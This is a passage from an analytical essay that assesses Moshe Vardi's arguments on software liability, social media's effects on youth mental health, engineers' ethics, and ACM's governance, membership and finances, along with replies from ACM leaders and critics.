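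Suppose a security fix would cost a software company $1 million. Without the fix, customers would lose $10 million, and the company would lose $200,000 in sales. Society would be far better off with the fix, but the company would save $800,000 by leaving it out. Economists call the customers' loss an externality, a cost that the price of the product does not include.

The licence that customers must click to accept usually protects the company from almost all liability if they sue. Companies say that users consented to these terms. Vardi replied that users have no power to negotiate, and that courts have often struck unfair terms out of such contracts. He wanted strict liability, under which a maker pays for the harm its product does even if nobody was negligent. The company in the example would then face a loss of $10.2 million and would pay for the fix. Biczók, Romanosky and Liu (2025)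 similarly argue in *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software* that software stays poor largely because consumers bear most of the harm.

Vardi cited the Code of Hammurabi as a precedent. Under this Babylonian law of almost 4,000 years ago, a builder was put to death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner. But a house can collapse on its own, while a cyberattack involves an attacker and often a customer who has not installed the latest update, so a court would have to divide the blame. Strict liability might also drive out small firms and volunteers who give their software away. In 2024 the European Union adopted a directive that applies strict liability to software sold from December 2026. It exempts free software developed outside any business, and lets individuals claim for injury, damaged property or lost data. A company in Colonial's position could not use it to recover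 lost income.

### Has social media harmed young people?

The most serious factual claim in these columns is that social media and smartphones have damaged young people's mental health. In January 2024 Vardi noted that the suicide rate among American children aged 10 to 14 had nearly tripled between 2007 and 2017. Apple released the iPhone in June 2007 and Facebook released its iPhone app a year later, and Vardi asked whether the timing was a coincidence.

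The dates prove little, partly because a comparison that starts in 2007 starts from a low point. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the rate fell from 1.5 per 100,000 in 2000 to 0.9 in 2007, then rose to 2.5 in 2017. Few children had smartphones in the first years of the rise; the Pew Research Center found that only 23% of Americans aged 12 to 17 had one in 2011. Vardi also quoted a statement in an internal Facebook document that the company made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. That figure came from asking girls who already felt bad about their bodies whether Instagram made them feel worse, and people can be mistaken about the causes of their own feelings.

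In 2018 he relied on a paper in *Clinical Psychological Science* by Jean Twenge and colleagues. Using surveys of about 500,000 American adolescents, they found that those who spent more time on screens reported more symptoms of depression. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski reanalysed large surveys, including the ones Twenge had used, in thousands of ways. They found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being. Neither study establishes causation, since unhappy teenagers may spend more time online.

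Better evidence comes from studies in which something other than users' mood determined who had access. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) used Facebook's gradual rollout to American colleges between 2004 and 2006. Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations when Facebook reached their college, a small but measurable amount. In 2025 Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported an experiment with about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users before the 2020 American election. Those who left Facebook for six weeks felt better by 0.060 standard deviations than those who left for one week. For Instagram the figure was 0.041, and the benefit seemed to come mostly from women under 25. However, Christopher Ferguson (2024) combined 27 experiments and found an average effect so small that he could not distinguish it from zero.

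These studies make some harm likely, but an average effect of this size could hardly have tripled a suicide rate. However, the participants were mostly students and adults, not children of 10 to 14. A small average can also hide severe harm to a few people, and an experiment in which one person quits while all their friends stay cannot measure what happens when a whole school moves its social life online. The evidence supports Vardi if he means that social media contributed to the problem, but it does not show that social media was the main cause.

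### Can individual ethics change a business model?

If companies will not give up a profitable, legal business over moral qualms, it is hard to see what their employees' qualms can achieve. In his 2023 talk, Vardi said we should expect ethical conduct from people, not from corporations or machines. But in the 2025 column he quoted Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to make a man understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it. That is a reason to expect little from well-paid engineers.

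Markoff had offered a more hopeful example in 2018, the revolt of Google employees against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let its contract lapse, but other companies took over the work and the Pentagon still got its system. The employees changed what their own company did for a few years, but in 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons. Similarly, when an ACM conference on fairness suspended Google's sponsorship over the departures of Gebru and Mitchell, it registered a protest but did not affect Google's advertising business.

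Whistleblowers have achieved more, because they can give courts and lawmakers evidence that only the company has. Frances Haugen released Facebook's internal documents in 2021, and dozens of American states have since sued Meta. This suggests that the two halves of Vardi's position are connected. He argued in 2019 that law has to change the incentives, but passing and enforcing such laws depends partly on insiders who are willing to speak. Law doesn't always work either. American regulators fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 over its handling of personal data, but it kept the same business model.

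In a March 2023 interview, *Considering the Impact of Technology on Society*, Vardi recommended learning from the Amish, who judge new technology collectively. Their elders consider what it would do to the community before anyone adopts it. By his account, they reject cars, which would take people too far from home, but allow mobile phones, which help them talk to each other. Individual Amish people therefore don't have to resist a technology alone, as a Google engineer with doubts about advertising usually must.

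In 2019 Vardi doubted that more ethics teaching was the remedy, but he has since helped design a course on the ethics of technology at Rice. Instead of taking a final exam, students write an essay on their own response to professional responsibility. He finds some of the essays very moving. Many of his undergraduates still hope to work in Silicon Valley, where he thinks a new graduate probably earns more than an assistant professor.

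## What does he ask of the ACM, and how has it answered?

An engineer who objects to an employer's business model can do little alone, and Vardi has wanted computing professionals to act together through ACM. In his 2023 talk, he complained that the people who create the technology "lack a coherent voice". ACM had policy committees in the United States and Europe, a code of ethics and a place in the Partnership on AI, a group that includes several large technology companies. But nobody coordinated these efforts, and he wanted a central body inside ACM to do so.

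He gave a further reason in Communications of the ACM in July 2024, comparing researchers' worries about AI to climate change, which people cannot solve individually. He had searched the call for papers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, for the word "risk", and found it only in a warning about submissions that broke the rules. The criticism was a little unfair, as he partly admitted, because NeurIPS can send papers for ethics review. His better point was that AI researchers belong to several rival societies, so no single one can speak for them. He wrote that the general opinion was that ACM had "lost" AI many years before. He asked for one of the societies, not necessarily ACM, to convene a discussion of AI's future.

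ACM is still the obvious candidate because it is the largest society in the field. Its motto, "Advancing Computing as a Science & Profession", gives no purpose for the advance. For Vardi, the purpose is the public good, which he takes from the opening of ACM's Code of Ethics.

### Is computing a profession?

People usually expect a profession such as medicine to have a code of conduct, entry requirements and penalties for breaking the code. Computing has a code but no general entry requirement, since anyone can write software for a living without a degree, a licence or ACM membership.

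ACM's penalties are weak. It can expel a member. Joseph Konstan, a candidate for its presidency, said in *ACM Presidential Q&A Round 2* (2022) that it can also refuse or withdraw an award, ban someone from its conferences, or stop them publishing with it. These penalties would matter a lot to an academic, but an engineer at Facebook might hardly notice them.

Licensing would supply both an entry requirement and a serious penalty. In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers made software engineering a discipline it could license. The board expected regulation to improve the education of software professionals, according to a Rice University article on licensing that Vardi co-wrote. ACM's Council opposed licensing in 2000 because it considered it premature and believed it would not make software reliable. Few engineers wanted a licence. In 2018 the national body that sets American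 engineering examinations announced that it would drop the software examination, which 81 people had taken across five sittings.

Vardi has not made licensing one of his demands on ACM, although it would suit his view that law changes behaviour more reliably than conscience does. An engineer who could lose a licence would have good reason to refuse unsafe work. But licensing would do little about surveillance capitalism, because the executives who choose the business model would not need a licence.

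He has concentrated on ACM's honours. Nominators for its awards must now attest that, to the best of their knowledge, the candidate has not violated the Code. Vardi asked how this applies to the leaders of companies whose business he considers unethical, and pointed out that Google pays for the Turing Award's $1 million prize. In April 2022 someone asked the candidates for ACM president a similar question, whether surveillance capitalism violates the Code. *20 Questions for ACM Presidential Candidates* (2022) records two votes for that question and 22 for a proposal to give authors a share of ACM's download income. So few people voted that the result is weak evidence of what ACM's 100,000 members think, but it gives no sign that they are impatient for Vardi's reforms.

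### Two initiatives that ended quietly

In January 2018 Vardi wrote that ACM should be more active on social responsibility. Its leaders responded by asking him to convene a task force, and he presented its recommendations to the Executive Committee in April 2019. Three years later, he wrote in *An Association of the Members, by the Members, for the Members* that the response was "a thundering silence".

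The same column describes the end of the Future of Computing Academy, which ACM had announced in January 2017 to help younger professionals start new projects. The academy had some effect on the subject Vardi cared about. In 2018 several members proposed that peer reviewers expect authors to discuss the harm their research might do, and NeurIPS introduced a similar requirement in 2020. ACM's Council nevertheless approved dissolving the academy from September 2021. Vardi could find no trace of it on ACM's website, and the only announcement he found was a blog post by the academy's leaders. They wrote that the Executive Committee would look for the best way to involve people early in their careers.

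Vardi concluded that ACM's leaders wanted change but did not want to change themselves. He acknowledged hearing conflicting explanations for the academy's end but did not report them, so his readers could not judge whether it had failed on its merits. His evidence about the task force is stronger, because he presented the recommendations himself and would have known of any reply. He had also seen ACM relaunch the magazine, a reform its members had asked for.

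His worry about younger members was well founded. Andrew Chien, then editor-in-chief, wrote in Communications of the ACM in 2022 that membership had stayed at about 100,000 since 1998, while computing had grown enormously. The median member was 45, and many of the younger ones were students. Chien wanted 500,000 members by 2032, which requires about 17% growth a year. At that rate, ACM would have had about 160,000 members by 2025, but it had 103,009.

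### The agency trilemma

Vardi offered a structural explanation in a May 2021 Communications of the ACM column, "The Agency Trilemma and ACM". Economists speak of a principal-agent problem when one person (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal) but has different interests. Company managers, for example, may look after themselves at the shareholders' expense. Vardi used "trilemma" for cases with two kinds of agent, who may also disagree with each other. ACM's members have elected officers and permanent staff, just as citizens have elected politicians and permanent civil servants.

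The officers are supposed to supervise the staff on the members' behalf. But they are volunteers with other jobs who typically serve for two years, while most of the staff work full time and stay on. The staff therefore know more, and Vardi argued that this gives them more power. He praised the staff as competent and dedicated, but noted that very few are computing professionals.

His example was open access, which lets anyone read research papers for free. In December 2019 more than 135 publishers, including ACM, endorsed a letter urging President Trump not to require immediate free access to federally funded research. Many ACM members were furious. The following January ACM's president, Cherri Pancake, wrote to the White House science office to express regret, and in June the Council voted for a five-year transition to open access. Vardi linked the endorsement to the staff's fear of losing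 publishing income, a fear he called valid. He suggested giving officers longer terms and more influence over operations, and giving more authority to the chief executive, who usually comes from the computing community.

The magazine printed Pancake's answer, *In Response to 'Vardi's Insights'*, beside the column. She wrote that Vardi had asked for her comments beforehand but had left several factual errors uncorrected. By her account, ACM had discussed a plan for open access with its Council as early as 2016, and volunteers had approved each step. She said her January letter was not a retraction, because it still opposed the proposed rule and regretted only that the publishers' letter had emphasised commercial interests over those of non-profit publishers. She added that the June 2020 vote sped up a transition that had already begun.

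Pancake's argument is stronger on the details. Vardi wrote that the president had signed the letter "only to retract it a month later", which is too strong if ACM still opposed the rule. He also made the June vote sound like the start of the policy, although he mentioned the pilot that preceded it. He had no direct evidence that the staff were behind the endorsement. He admitted that he was not privy to the deliberations, and inferred the staff's influence from concerns he had often heard them express.

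Her reply is less convincing on the wider question of a gap between ACM and its members. The volunteers who approved each step sat on boards and committees, so their approval does not show that ordinary members agreed. She says herself that the Council shortened the timetable because of members' feedback, which suggests that members wanted open access sooner than their leaders had planned. Chien added a note to the exchange agreeing that the interests of members, officers and staff are not always aligned.

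Konstan gave Vardi some support a year later. ACM's bylaws make the chief executive responsible for its general administration, and Konstan conceded that this had not been the practice for a long time. ACM kept its promise on open access about six months late, opening all its publications in January 2026.

In 2022, ACM's president and chief executive, Kotsis and Hanson, regretted in *Our ACM Community* that some people inside ACM spoke of it as something apart from themselves. They argued that ACM is its volunteers, members and staff, and that it needs secure finances to sign contracts for nearly 200 conferences. Vardi wrote "ACM is us!" the same year, but he meant it as a standard that ACM was failing to meet, whereas Kotsis and Hanson thought ACM already met it.

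### Responsible AI and ACM 4.0

ACM's policy office issued a *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. Vardi's *Who Is Responsible Around Here?*, published in Communications of the ACM in March 2023, discussed ChatGPT, a White House "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" and an ACM policy statement. He argued that people should stop talking about "Responsible AI" and that computing professionals should accept responsibility themselves, starting with ACM.

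The 2022 principles hold the organisations that use algorithms accountable for the results, although the phrase could suggest that software itself is responsible. Vardi's real disagreement with them is that he wants the people who build the systems to be accountable as well. ACM next issued principles for generative AI, which its special interest group on AI published in September 2023 (ACM SIGAI, 2023). These added recommendations on limits of use, ownership, control of personal data and the correction of errors. They are sensible, but they do not commit ACM to anything like the central body Vardi had asked for.

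Yannis Ioannidis, who beat Konstan for the ACM presidency in 2022, responded to Vardi more directly. In his first letter to members, *To the Members of ACM*, Ioannidis conceded that ACM had no adequate way to teach professionals about its Code, and promised campaigns, events and a hotline for ethical questions. He then drew up ACM 4.0, a plan for the society's next 25 years with ten presidential task forces, and described it in Communications of the ACM.

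Several of the task forces covered issues Vardi had complained about. One would look for ways to attract younger people, and another would examine the bylaws, including how long officers serve. A third would promote the Code, which was written for individuals, and consider how it might apply to companies. Vardi had raised a similar question about Google and Facebook.

Ioannidis wanted all the reports by early autumn, but in his statement for the 2024 election he described the task forces as still "being set up" (Ioannidis, 2024). He won a second term, so ACM had the same president for four years. The officers elected in 2026 again have two-year terms, so Vardi's proposal has not changed the length of terms.

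### A discipline in crisis

Vardi asked in the title of his 2024 column whether computing was a discipline in crisis. In November 2025 he answered yes in *Computing Is Indeed a Discipline in Crisis* (Vardi, 2025). He argued that large companies increasingly dominate AI research while American universities lose federal money, foreign students and good job prospects for their graduates. He compared the situation to earlier cycles of speculation and collapse.

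There is good evidence for the funding crisis. Computer Architecture Today's *The Research Pipeline is Stalling* reported that the US National Science Foundation had cancelled more than 1,000 research projects within a few days, halting about $739 million. The National Institutes of Health tried to limit what it pays universities for laboratories and administration to 15% of a grant's direct costs, though courts suspended the limit, as Vardi noted in *Big Tech, You Need Academia. Speak Up!* Foreign students matter because they make up about 65% of doctoral students in computing in North America.

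By July 2026 he was more worried about computing itself. His column in Communications of the ACM that month, "Whither Computing?", began with a meeting with 20 doctoral students who wondered whether they had chosen the wrong subject. They feared for their grants and expected fewer undergraduates to choose computer science, which would mean fewer teaching jobs. Vardi recalled that enrolment had also fallen in the early 2000s, after the dot-com crash and the scare over offshoring, and that the field had recovered. He thought this decline was different because AI coding agents were taking over the junior jobs in which people learn to become senior developers. He added that universities could no longer rely on homework, and that coding, the most basic skill they taught, might lose its value.

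Twenty students from one department is a small sample. Vardi also cited software job advertisements on the website Indeed, which peaked around mid-2022. ChatGPT came out that November, so AI cannot have started the decline. In a 2025 study of American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found better evidence for his view. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while older developers had done much better. A general slump in technology would probably have hurt both groups, although companies short of money often stop hiring beginners first.

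Vardi asked ACM's next leaders to hold a "deep conversation" about what its motto now means for education, research and the profession. His model was the offshoring task force he had co-chaired. That is a reasonable precedent, though a new task force would have to study many occupations besides IT.

### A society or a publisher?

The issue with Vardi's column also carried an editorial by James Larus, now the magazine's editor-in-chief, called "Wither ACM? Publish and Perish?" Larus argued that ACM has turned from a professional society into a publisher. He said that its conferences no longer unite the field, that it rarely takes positions on important topics, and that he had not seen its name in the recent debates about AI. In 2024, he wrote, memberships brought in $1.4 million (6%) of ACM's $25.2 million revenue, and its Digital Library of publications $19.3 million (77%). If every member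 left, the budget would hardly change, but ACM would lose the volunteers who do most of the work.

These can hardly be ACM's total figures. Larus took them from an article on the finances of ACM's publications. Vardi put ACM's annual expenses at close to $50 million in 2022, and Tom Crick, its new secretary and treasurer, describes its revenue as "comfortably in nine figures" in *New role* (2026). The figure for membership income also looks too small. Dues are $99, or $42 for students, so even if all 103,009 members paid the student rate, they would bring in $4.3 million. Some members in poorer countries pay less, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

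Larus's main point still holds after the correction. If every member paid the full $99, dues would come to about $10 million, at most a tenth of the revenue Crick describes. But the Digital Library's share would be much smaller than 77%, so ACM may depend less on publishing than Larus thinks.

He also exaggerates ACM's silence. The ACM U.S. Technology Policy Committee has authority to take positions on American technology policy, as its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2024) explains, and ACM has published two sets of principles on AI. His complaint that such statements have not influenced public debate is harder to answer.

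Vardi and Larus both think ACM is failing as a professional society, and both want its members to discuss what to do. Vardi mainly wants them to discuss the future of computing, with ACM leading the discussion. Larus wants ACM's leaders to tell members openly that it has become a publisher, and then ask whether they want to belong to one. In 2021 Vardi blamed the distance between members, officers and staff, which longer terms of office might reduce. Larus argues that publishing income sets ACM's priorities. If he is right, longer terms would not help much.

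*Wither/Whither the ACM* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, suggests that ACM has probably not been a true professional society for a long time. ACM holds no annual meeting for the whole field, and the Computing Research Association takes the lead on research and brings department heads together. According to the post, this arrangement worked well while computing was growing, but because of AI it is now unclear what a computer scientist is.

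The new officers took over on 1 July 2026, with Elisa Bertino of Purdue University as president. On 28 July ACM (2026) named Alison Derbenwick Miller chief executive from 3 August. She had spent more than 30 years at Oracle, where she ran its programmes for research and education, and her degrees are in history, communication and law. Vardi wanted a chief executive with more authority, and her decade as an ACM volunteer may help her use it. However, the team is not very new, since Bertino, Crick, Derbenwick Miller and the new vice president, Rashmi Mohan, all sat on the previous Council.

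In the announcement, Derbenwick Miller spoke of AI's effects on society and a "commitment to the public good", and Bertino described ACM as a home for the computing community. Neither addressed Vardi's proposal for a task force or Larus's question about publishing. Crick came closer, writing about a gap between what the Council decides and what most members experience, and he promised to explain later what he thought his job should focus on. ACM also scheduled an AI Leadership Summit for 30 August to 2 September, with sessions on governance, ethics and work. ACM's previous leaders had planned the summit, and it was already advertised in the issue that carried Vardi's and Larus's appeals.
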